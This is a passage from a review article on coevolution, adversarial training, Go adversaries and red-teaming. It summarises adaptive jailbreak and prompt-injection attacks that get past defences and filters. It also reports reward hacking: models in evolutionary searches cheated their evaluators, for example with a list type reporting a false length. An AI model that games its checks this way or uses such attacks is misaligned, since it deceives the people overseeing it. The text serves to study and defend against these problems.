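The calculation uses *log-odds*. For a belief *p*, the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a belief of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Evidence from different tests can then simply be added:

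new log-odds = old log-odds + *η* × (sum of Δ over the tests).

The learning rate *η*, at most 1, slows the updates down so that the search doesn't settle too early. If the current belief in a test is *b*, a pass contributes

Δ = ln[(*b* + *α*(1 − *b*)) / (*βb* + *γ*(1 − *b*))],

and a failure contributes

Δ = ln[(1 − *α*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *β*)*b* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *b*))].

In both formulas, the top line is the chance that a correct program would give this result, and the bottom line is the chance that a wrong one would.

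The worked examples from the problem statement are *anchors*. The search fixes their belief at 1 and never removes them. With *b* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, passing an anchor gives Δ = ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Failing one gives Δ = −∞ and drops the program's belief to zero, because a correct program can't fail a valid test.

For example, a new program passes one anchor and then runs on a generated test with a belief of 0.2. With *η* = 1, passing the generated test gives Δ = ln(0.28/0.24) = 0.15, and failing it gives Δ = ln(0.72/0.76) = −0.05.

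| Step | Δ | Log-odds | Belief in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| Passes one anchor | 1.61 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Then passes the generated test | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Or fails it instead | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

An unproven test therefore has very little influence on a program, and a wrong one can't easily bring down a correct program.

The same result also changes the belief in the test, using matching formulas with *α* and *β* swapped. BACE applies the anchors first, so the program now has a belief of 0.56. If it passes the generated test, belief in the test rises from 0.2 to 0.49. If it fails, belief in the test falls to 0.10. A new program that passes a test with a belief of 0.49 gains 0.88 in log-odds instead of 0.15. Belief therefore spreads from the anchors to the programs that pass them, and from those programs to the generated tests they pass.

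A language model then writes new programs and tests in alternate generations. When two programs pass and fail exactly the same tests, BACE looks for an input on which their outputs differ. It doesn't know which output is right, so it adds a separate test for each, even though at least one must be wrong, and relies on later updates to distinguish them. It also keeps only one test from any group that gives identical results on every program, so that near-copies don't count as independent evidence.

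### How far the anchors can be trusted

Silva and Perera consider it essential that a test lose credibility when bad programs pass it. With their error rates, a pass lowers the test's credibility whenever the belief that the program is correct is below about 5%. If that belief is zero, a pass multiplies the test's odds of being valid by *β*/*γ* = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.

This works only if *γ* is larger than *β*, meaning that wrong programs pass broken tests more often than valid ones. Wang and colleagues measured the opposite, with wrong programs passing 9.1% of broken tests and 36.5% of valid ones. With those figures, the same pass would multiply the test's odds of being valid by four, so bad programs would make the tests they pass look better. The measurement comes from a different model and different problems, so it doesn't prove that BACE's rates are wrong. But Silva and Perera chose their rates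 by trying various settings and checking whether the search converged, which isn't evidence that wrong programs and broken tests behave that way.

The anchors can also create too much confidence. If *η* is 1, passing three examples raises the belief that a program is correct from 0.2 to 0.97 before it has run on any other test. That would be reasonable if each example independently caught 80% of wrong programs. However, the language model can read the examples in the problem statement, and a program that stored the three answers would also reach 0.97. A program based on a misreading that doesn't affect the examples passes them too, and it can then raise the belief in tests that contain the same misreading.

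Silva and Perera tested BACE on 80 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Its closest competitor was CodeSIM, which doesn't generate tests and instead has the model plan a solution and simulate it on the worked examples. These are the averages of three runs, with standard deviations:

| Model | CodeSIM | BACE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 64.2% ± 7.5 | 66.7% ± 4.4 | 2.5 |
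| Qwen2.5-Coder-7b | 24.2% ± 2.6 | 29.6% ± 1.9 | 5.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 67.5% ± 6.5 | 72.5% ± 2.5 | 5.0 |

BACE did better with all three models, but by only two to four problems. With GPT-5-Mini, the lead was smaller than the variation between runs of either method.

A second experiment used the 37 hardest problems and GPT-OSS-120b to find out which parts of BACE matter:

| Method | Problems solved |
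|---|---|
| Ask the model once | 26.1% |
| Generate a population and pick a program that passes the anchors | 29.7% |
| The same, but pick the one that also passes the most generated tests | 33.3% |
| Evolve programs using only the anchors | 41.4% |
| Evolve programs using the anchors and fixed generated tests | 44.1% |
| Evolve both programs and tests (full BACE) | 49.6% |

Evolving the programs made the largest difference. Evolving the tests as well added 5.5 points, or about two problems, which is similar to the small gain in CoCoEvo.

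Every method in the table except the first uses the anchors, so the experiment doesn't show what they contribute. The claim that anchors stop programs and tests from drifting into shared errors rests on the mathematics and on what Silva and Perera saw while developing the system. They leave evolution without anchors to future work. CoCoEvo used no examples and still improved on random picking, so some improvement is possible without anchors, but the two systems haven't been compared directly. Silva and Perera left CoCoEvo out because its code was not available.

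### Training a coder and a tester together

CoCoEvo and BACE leave the language model unchanged. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to make the model better at writing both programs and tests, by making high-reward responses more likely. The coder and the tester still create challenges for each other, as in coevolution, but training improves the models rather than a population of programs.

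In CURE, a system developed by Wang and colleagues, a single model writes both the programs and the tests, 16 of each for every training problem. CURE needs trusted tests but not a known correct program, and it counts a program as correct if it passes all the trusted tests. The reward for each program is the number of trusted tests it passes.

The tester's reward depends on which of the 16 programs pass its test. If every correct program passes, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail. If any correct program fails, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass. Suppose six programs are correct and ten are wrong. If all six correct programs pass and seven of the wrong ones fail, the reward is 7. If one of the correct programs had failed too, the reward would be −3, because three wrong programs passed. The reward is 0 for a trivial test that every program passes and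 for an impossible test that every program fails.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, which gave a test 1 whenever all the correct programs passed it. This encouraged lenient tests. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests, compared with 36.5% under the full reward, and 14.7% of the invalid ones, compared with 9.1%. Writing easy tests doesn't raise the model's reward as a coder, because only the trusted tests count towards it. CURE raised the share of correct programs by an average of 5.3 percentage points in two models. When the models wrote 16 programs and used 16 of their own tests to choose one, the gain was 9 points.

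In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the tester reads the program before writing tests, so it can target particular bugs. Wang, Yan and colleagues argue that this is unsafe when one model is both coder and tester and the coder is rewarded on the generated tests, because the model can write itself easy tests and gain more reward as coder than it loses as tester. Code-A1 therefore trains two separate models. The coder earns more reward when its programs pass and the tester earns more when they fail, so neither gains by helping the other. The single-model system used for comparison hid the code from the tester, so the results don't show how often a single model that could see the code would write itself easy tests.

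To stop the tester from inventing wrong answers, Code-A1 runs every test on a correct reference program. It discards duplicates and tests that cause an error, and replaces wrong expected answers with the reference program's output. Half of the tester's reward depends on the share of its tests that were valid as written, and half on difficulty. Without the validity half, training became unstable and the tester's combined score for accuracy and bug-finding fell from 7.14 to 3.94. The tester wrote trivial tests when validity was its only reward.

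In the smallest model, hiding the code from the tester reduced the coder's accuracy on the HumanEval+ benchmark from 72.7% to 68.7%. One program for finding three numbers that add up to zero passed all the human-written tests even though it returned duplicate answers. The trained tester exposed the bug with lists containing repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1.

Code-A1 also stores the tests that programs have failed and reuses them in later training, which prevents some old bugs from returning. Unlike de Jong's archive, it drops a test once the programs pass it, so it can't guarantee that progress will last. Compared with training on a fixed set of human-written tests, Code-A1 improved average accuracy by 0.4 to 1 point, depending on model size.

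Both systems still depend on a trusted answer key during training. If Code-A1's reference program had a bug, its wrong outputs would be treated as correct, and CURE would count a wrong program as correct if the trusted tests missed its fault. In a further CURE experiment that came closer to doing without a key, Wang and colleagues trained a new coder using only rewards from a tester they had already trained. After 150 training steps, the coder had improved about as much as one trained on trusted tests. The tester didn't change during this run, so it couldn't adapt to the coder or collude with it, but its own earlier training had relied on trusted tests.

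## Adversarial training and red-teaming experiments

Code-A1 rewards a tester for making a neural network's output fail. Researchers had already trained image classifiers on hard inputs for more than a decade, because a network can mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training searches for such changes while the network is learning and trains it on the changed photographs.

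### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a single formula:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

*x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *θ* is the network's settings, often millions of numbers. The loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. *S* is the set of permitted changes *δ*, and E means the average over all images. The inner part is a search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer part is a search for settings that keep the loss low even after that change.

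Many experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as horses and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255, and *S* usually lets each value change by up to 8. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of images and add a random permitted change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each brightness value.
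3. Move every value by a small amount, typically 2, in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has passed the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about ten times.
5. Adjust the network's settings to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping their original labels.

Steps 1 to 4 are the inner search, called *projected gradient descent* (PGD), and step 5 is the outer update. With ten search steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

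A simplified classifier shows why random changes can't replace this search. Suppose it adds some of the 3,072 values and subtracts the rest. Changing every value by 8 in the harmful direction shifts the total by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only 8 × √3,072 ≈ 443.

The formula combines two solution concepts by taking the worst case over the changes to each image and then averaging over images. An image that the network always gets wrong is therefore only one term in the average, whereas under maximin it would determine the whole score.

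If the loss is low for every permitted change, no attack within *S* can succeed. PGD can't confirm this, because it searches for harmful changes and may miss the worst one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better. Their best networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

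### How this compares with hosts and parasites

| | Hillis's sorting networks | Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Search for tests | A second population breeds and mutates | The training program follows the network's gradient |
| Possible tests | 65,536 binary lists | About 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions of each photograph |
| Past tests | Successful parasites have offspring | The program discards each altered image after one update |
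| Learners | 65,536 networks on a grid | One network |
| Answer key | A check that the output is in order | The label of the original photograph |

Each of the 3,072 values in a photograph has 17 whole-number options, which gives 17^3,072 possible altered photographs. PGD can search this space in ten steps only because the gradient shows how to change every value at once. Hillis's parasites had to improve by trial and error, using only the number of tests their hosts failed.

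The program builds each altered image from the original photograph rather than from earlier altered images, so there is no lasting population of tests that could cycle with the network or settle into a stable state where they stop challenging it. But there is also no archive like de Jong's to preserve old tests, so the network can forget how to handle one kind of change while it learns to handle another. The search will find the forgotten kind again if it becomes harmful enough.

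Keeping every test close to a real photograph also prevents the drift that Pagie and Mitchell saw, in which rules adapted to strings that almost never occur at random. But it leaves a large test gap, because the search excludes everything outside *S*, such as a rotated photograph or one taken in fog.

The comparison with Hillis's work is weakest on the learner's side, because adversarial training adjusts a single network, while Hillis's grid maintained many competing designs.

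The answer keys also differ in reliability. A sorting program's output can be checked exactly, but the label of an altered photograph is correct only if the picture still shows the same thing. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this in a small study of images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, so people would score only about 90% on the same test. An attack that searches for failures will favour such images, just as tests with wrong answers made good parasites in CoCoEvo.

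### Overfitting to the training attack

Before PGD, researchers used a cheaper inner search that took one large step along the gradient. Networks trained this way resisted one-step attacks and failed against stronger ones. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the outcome depended on small details of the search:

| One-step search during training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a 50-step attack |
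|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

In both failures, the network trained only on brightness changes of exactly 8. A step of 8 from the original image takes every brightness value exactly to the limit, and so does a step of 16 from any permitted starting point. With a random start and a shorter step, the changes varied in size and the training gave real protection. The fixed size was an accidental regularity, like the strict alternation of food and poison, and randomisation removed it in both cases.

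Wong and colleagues named the problem *catastrophic overfitting*. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because the network fits the weak attack rather than the training images. Testing on new images would not reveal it unless the tester also used a stronger attack.

Other defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect, which attackers could get around. Disengagement also leaves the search for tests without guidance, but a network with obfuscated gradients still has weaknesses to find.

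Researchers now usually measure image robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 75.28% of attacked images correctly, compared with 46% in 2017. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier scored 99.5%. On average, the 98 networks trained for the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit scored 7.6 points lower on unaltered images than their ordinary counterparts. This figure is approximate because some robust networks could only be compared with ordinary networks of a similar design.

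Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. As computing power increases, the curves level off at about 90%, close to the team's estimate for people. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

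In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The rules determine who has won, so the scoring is not in doubt. The strongest public program, KataGo, learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is far stronger than any human player.

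Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo, which they kept fixed. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It first played early versions of KataGo that did little searching, then moved to harder opponents once it won often enough.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which exploited a different weakness. KataGo builds a large ring of stones and treats it as safe even when it is in danger of capture. The second adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million.

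Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. Each adversary therefore forms an intransitive loop with KataGo and the amateurs, as in rock–paper–scissors. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among very strong players. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's training by self-play resembles coevolution, because each version faces opponents that improve along with it. But those opponents all evaluate positions the same way it does. If both sides evaluate a vulnerable ring of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the weakness goes untested through millions of games.

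### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent did. The original adversary then stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair against new adversaries and also tried a more thorough repair.

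Their method, *iterated adversarial training*, alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round they first trained KataGo until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games again or used up its computing budget.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
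|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| 2022, before any repair | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
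| May 2024, trained on more positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024, trained on more positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

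In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rules then forbid the recapture it needs.

The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. The final version lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. The separately trained adversary, which was kept out of the nine rounds as a test, did well at 512 visits but hardly ever won at 4,096. Even so, the ninth-round adversary won more than half its games at 4,096 visits, using a variant of the ring attack that people find no harder to counter than the original.

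One possible cause was KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small patches of the board and might misjudge large shapes. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a different design, the vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. A retrained ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They also mention a more robust but still vulnerable hybrid of the two designs, the subject of *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024).

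### Cycling, over-specialisation or a test gap

A reader of the blog post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* suggested that such training might cycle, only moving the weakness around. Tseng and colleagues' results can be used to check this, because they played the adversary from every round against KataGo from every round. Cycling would make later versions of KataGo lose to old adversaries again, but with a modest amount of search, each version usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to KataGo's training data, which still included games from every previous round and so worked as an archive.

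There is some evidence of over-specialisation. The final version lost 66% of its games against the KataGo it had started from, with both at 4,096 visits, so its general play had got worse. But over-specialisation usually means losing a quality that the tests have stopped measuring. Every round tested KataGo on ring attacks, and its defence against them improved without becoming reliable.

This is better described as a gap in the tests that closed too slowly. An amateur can beat every variant of the attack with the same idea, capturing the stones inside the ring before losing the ring, but KataGo seems to have learned each variant more or less separately. Each adversary grew out of the previous one, so nine rounds produced nine closely related tests, which were probably far from a complete evaluation set in de Jong and Pollack's sense. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing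 as defending against them, which limited the number of rounds.

A more varied set of opponents might help. In *league training*, a program plays against a population of past and specialised opponents. *PSRO* (policy-space response oracles) repeatedly adds a new strategy trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared programs trained by such methods with one trained alone, in a two-player game other than Go. The population methods generally produced programs that were harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them. Tseng and colleagues propose trying PSRO on Go, which would test whether the lack of variety was the main problem.

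### Red-teaming language models

Most attacks on language models are *jailbreaks* or *prompt injections*. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. In the simplest form of red-teaming, testers try a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed.

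A fixed list of attacks is a poor test of a new defence, because the developer can fit the defence to the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

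One of their automated attacks was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the evolved attacks succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 2% for a benchmark's fixed attacks. Attacks got past PIGuard, a separate filter, 71% of the time.

MetaSecAlign's developers trained it on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early work on images, where training on precomputed changes to the images also failed against new attacks. They argue that only searching for new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, has given meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

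Automated search was still weaker than a large group of people. On a selected set of cases, the evolved attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded every time. This doesn't mean that a typical person beats the algorithm.

Red-teaming also needs a way to decide whether an attack has worked. Many studies use another language model as the judge, and an attack that searches for high scores may find text that the judge wrongly counts as a successful attack on the target. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their attacks by hand.

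The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is still large for newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that in campaigns of 50,000 attempts to disguise forbidden requests, at most 0.2% succeeded. Adaptive attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against its successor, Fable 5, and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1. These rates are much lower than those Nasr and colleagues reported, but the targets and attacks were different.

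Part of the apparent decline in robustness from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from fewer refusals. On matched adversarial prompts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. An adaptive branching-search attack succeeded on 8.75% of all prompts against Fable 5.1 and 5.02% against Fable 5. Among the prompts that the models answered, the rates were closer, at 12.1% and 9.7%. With single persuasive messages, success rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, and the gap remained among answered prompts, so the study treats that change as a real loss of robustness. A test that counts only harmful answers has the familiar problem of an omitted objective, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

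### Searching for many kinds of attack

A search that keeps only its most successful attacks may end up with many versions of the same one, as happened with the rings in Go. *Quality-diversity* algorithms avoid this by dividing candidates into categories and keeping the best one found in each. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, applies this method to attacks on language models, sorting them by subject and style. A weak attack survives if it is the best of its kind, much as lexicase selection protects a specialist.

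*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses a quality-diversity search called MADRID to find situations where game-playing agents fail. MADRID needs no gradient and trains no adversary, so it may take much less compute than the Go attacks. Evolved attacks can also test systems that look for dishonest agents. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) evolved strategies for an impostor in a group of agents discussing chess moves. The paper describes such attacks as necessary for exposing weak detectors.

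These searches produce a wider range of tests, but developers still have to decide how to respond. Training attackers and defenders together automates that step.

### Attackers and defenders that adapt to each other

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had AI agents take turns writing programs to attack and defend robots. Of 40 attacks, 30 stopped an undefended humanoid robot from reaching its goal. When the experimenters then paired attacks with defences, the robot reached its goal in only 25 of 120 runs.

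In 90 of those runs, the attack had worked against the undefended robot, and the defended robot succeeded in 11. In the other 30, the attack had failed against the undefended robot, yet the defended robot succeeded in only 14. The defences caused no failures when there was no attack, but some may have made otherwise harmless attacks harmful. Individual defences fixed specific failures, but new attacks then targeted those defences, and some kinds of attack remained unsolved.

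The closest recent parallel to Hillis's experiment concerns AI agents that use tools such as email. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, left the language model unchanged and evolved its *harness*, the surrounding program that decides what the model sees, which tools it can use and which actions need checking. The work had three stages:

1. A language model repeatedly picked an existing harness, studied its failures and wrote a modified version. A version could have descendants only if it kept at least 80% of the original harness's successes on ordinary work.
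2. A second search evolved prompt injections, which the researchers call *stressors*, against the strongest harnesses. It kept a stressor only if the attack succeeded and the agent still completed the user's task.
3. The search for harnesses continued, with the stressors as extra tests.

On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of attacks fell from 50.4% to 3.0%. The agent completed 28 of 60 ordinary tasks, up from 27, and did slightly more of its work correctly while under attack. The requirement to stay useful mattered, since an earlier defence, CaMeL, blocked every attack in the same comparison but completed none of the 60 tasks.

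The researchers also protected the evaluator by running each harness in isolation, without access to the network, the tools' internal code or the scoring program. This should prevent exploits in which a candidate deletes the answers.

To measure the effect of the stressors, they continued the search from the same point with and without stressors, allowing 128 new harnesses each time. Among harnesses at least as useful as the one they selected, the best from the search with stressors allowed 17 of 560 attacks to succeed, and the best from the search without them allowed 146. That comparison favours the stressors, because the selected harness came from the search that used them and set the standard of usefulness for both. By a fairer measure, the search with stressors produced four acceptable harnesses that allowed at most 32 successful attacks and the search without them produced one, a difference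 that could easily be due to chance.

A further experiment used stressors generated by fixed rules, the kind of comparison that Hillis's paper lacked. The resulting harness also reduced the rate of successful attacks on the benchmark to 3.0%, but it was less useful. Harnesses evolved against adaptive stressors did about as well on the rule-based attacks and better on the adaptive ones. Evolving the tests therefore seems to have improved the balance between safety and usefulness without further lowering the attack rate on the benchmark.

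Keeping older harnesses available to modify had a clearer benefit. In 128 attempts starting from the original harness, a search that could return to any promising version reduced successful attacks to 9.3%. A search that always modified its latest acceptable version reduced them to 28.0%, but they then rose to 44.1%. De Jong's archive addresses the same kind of loss of progress.

The 3.0% figure covers the benchmark's own attacks, not attacks found by a new search against the finished harness. The experiment also had only one round of stressors. After nine rounds, KataGo beat almost every attack it had trained on but still lost to new ones, so a low rate on known attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist new ones.

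An attacker can also become too good for its partner to learn from. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets software problems for a solver. The challenger gets the highest reward when the solver's success rate is low but above zero, which should prevent disengagement. However, the paper shows that a sufficiently capable challenger can keep the solver at that rate without teaching it anything useful.

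Despite these parallels, work on neural networks seldom mentions coevolution in the evolutionary sense. Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to the statistician Abraham Wald. Tseng and colleagues cite league training and PSRO, but neither they nor *Evolution Under Fire* cites any of the research on hosts and parasites. Evolutionary researchers seem to pay more attention to the other field, since *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) discusses self-play in chess, Go and video games. We can't tell from a few reference lists how general this neglect of coevolution is, but it matters in practice because cycling, disengagement and archives are all directly relevant to training an attacker and a defender together.

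### Evaluators retrained alongside the model

In all these experiments the tests changed while the rule for judging success stayed the same. Training a language model on human preferences often changes the judge as well. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

probability of preferring *a* to *b* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

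For example, if *a* leads by 2 points, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. Training then rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model is only an approximation, so the language model may learn to give answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. This corrects errors that the people comparing the answers notice.

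In their survey of reward hacking, Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that the language model and the evaluator often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. They present this as part of a broader hypothesis about why reward hacking gets worse as models improve. The language model learns what the evaluator fails to notice, and later rounds of training can make the error permanent.

This could happen, for example, if people recognise a certain mistake only when they see it next to an answer without it. If a proportion *p* of the model's answers contain the mistake, a random pair has a 2*p*(1 − *p*) chance of including one answer of each kind. That is 50% when half the answers contain the mistake, 9.5% when 95% do and about 2% when 99% do. Once more than half the answers contain the mistake, the reward model can learn less about it from new comparisons as it becomes more common.

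Using an AI judge instead of people can make this worse. A judge trained on similar data may make the same mistakes as the model it assesses, and comparing more answers won't correct them. CoCoEvo has a similar weakness.

The shared error is hard to detect from training results alone, because the model's scores are high and the evaluator's scores match its training data. Detecting it requires a source that neither network has influenced, such as experts who check the answers against evidence. *Evolution Under Fire* could keep its scoring rules fixed because a program can check whether an agent carried out an attacker's instruction, but no comparable program can check whether an answer is honest or gives good advice.

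## Reports of exploits in evolutionary search driven by language models

In *Evolution Under Fire*, a language model rewrote the program around an AI agent, and an automatic evaluator scored each version. Since 2025 many evolutionary searches have worked this way, with a language model replacing random mutation. Most of the published exploits from these searches have been published as case reports rather than controlled experiments, but some reports describe in detail what went wrong and how the researchers fixed it.

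### How the search works

The best-known system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, list what a user has to supply: a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve shares with open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve:

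1. Choose a parent from the stored programs, usually one with a high score.
2. Write a prompt containing the problem, the parent's code and its results, often with a few other programs as examples.
3. Ask a language model to improve the code.
4. Run the new program and score it.
5. Store the program and its score, so that it can become a parent later.

Most of these systems keep several separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. The searches can be cheap. Cheng and colleagues tried ten problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs on rented machines, and reported costs of at most $30 for 100 rounds.

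Selection still depends only on the score, as in older evolutionary algorithms. The difference is in the kinds of change the search can make.

### What a mutator that understands code can find

Some faults in an evaluator are almost impossible to exploit by accident. In Python, for example, the standard way to find a list's length is to call a function defined by the list's type. A program can define a new type of list that reports a false length, but it has to define the type, use the right name for the length function, return a suitable number and then use the new type for its output. None of these steps raises the score alone. If the whole change took ten particular symbols, each chosen from 100 possibilities, a random edit of ten symbols would get it right about once in 10²⁰ tries. A language model was trained on many such definitions, so it can write one in a single step.

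The sizes of the searches also suggest that finding an exploit no longer takes a huge number of attempts. Hillis's runs scored more than ten billion candidates. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) ran searches of between about 90 and 750 programs each. When they used the stronger of two OpenAI models, some programs got impossible scores of more than ten billion.

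Their task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. It is easy to show that no valid answer can reach 3. The circles have a total area of at most 1, so the squares of their radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, 26 numbers have the largest total when they are all equal, and that total is

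√(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

The mutators here were coding agents, which could test a program before submitting it. A second agent inspected the programs and classified 7.8% of the stronger model's as cheats under one set-up and 16.6% under another. It found none from the weaker model, but the inspector also used the weaker model, so it may have missed the same things. However, in the runs without an inspector, the weaker model's highest score was a plausible 2.636, so it probably didn't find the exploit that produced the enormous scores. These results suggest that models that are better at programming find more exploits, though they come from only one task, two models and two runs of each set-up.

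### A list with a false length

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, and the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments in that time. One mathematician reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". If the evaluator used this length to count the items in an answer, a program could get credit for more items than it had produced.

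Protecting the scoring code from editing didn't prevent the exploit, because the program changed the object that the scoring code examined. The interface also automatically critiqued the evaluator before each run, which evidently doesn't stop every exploit of this kind. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how the mathematician noticed the false length or repaired the evaluator. One simple repair would be to copy the answer item by item into an ordinary list and count the items in the copy.

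### A memory-saving rule that saved no memory

A language model stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt. This store, the *KV cache*, uses a lot of memory for long prompts, so engineers look for rules that discard the tokens least likely to matter. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for such rules. Each candidate scored every token and returned a list of the tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well the language model answered questions about the text.

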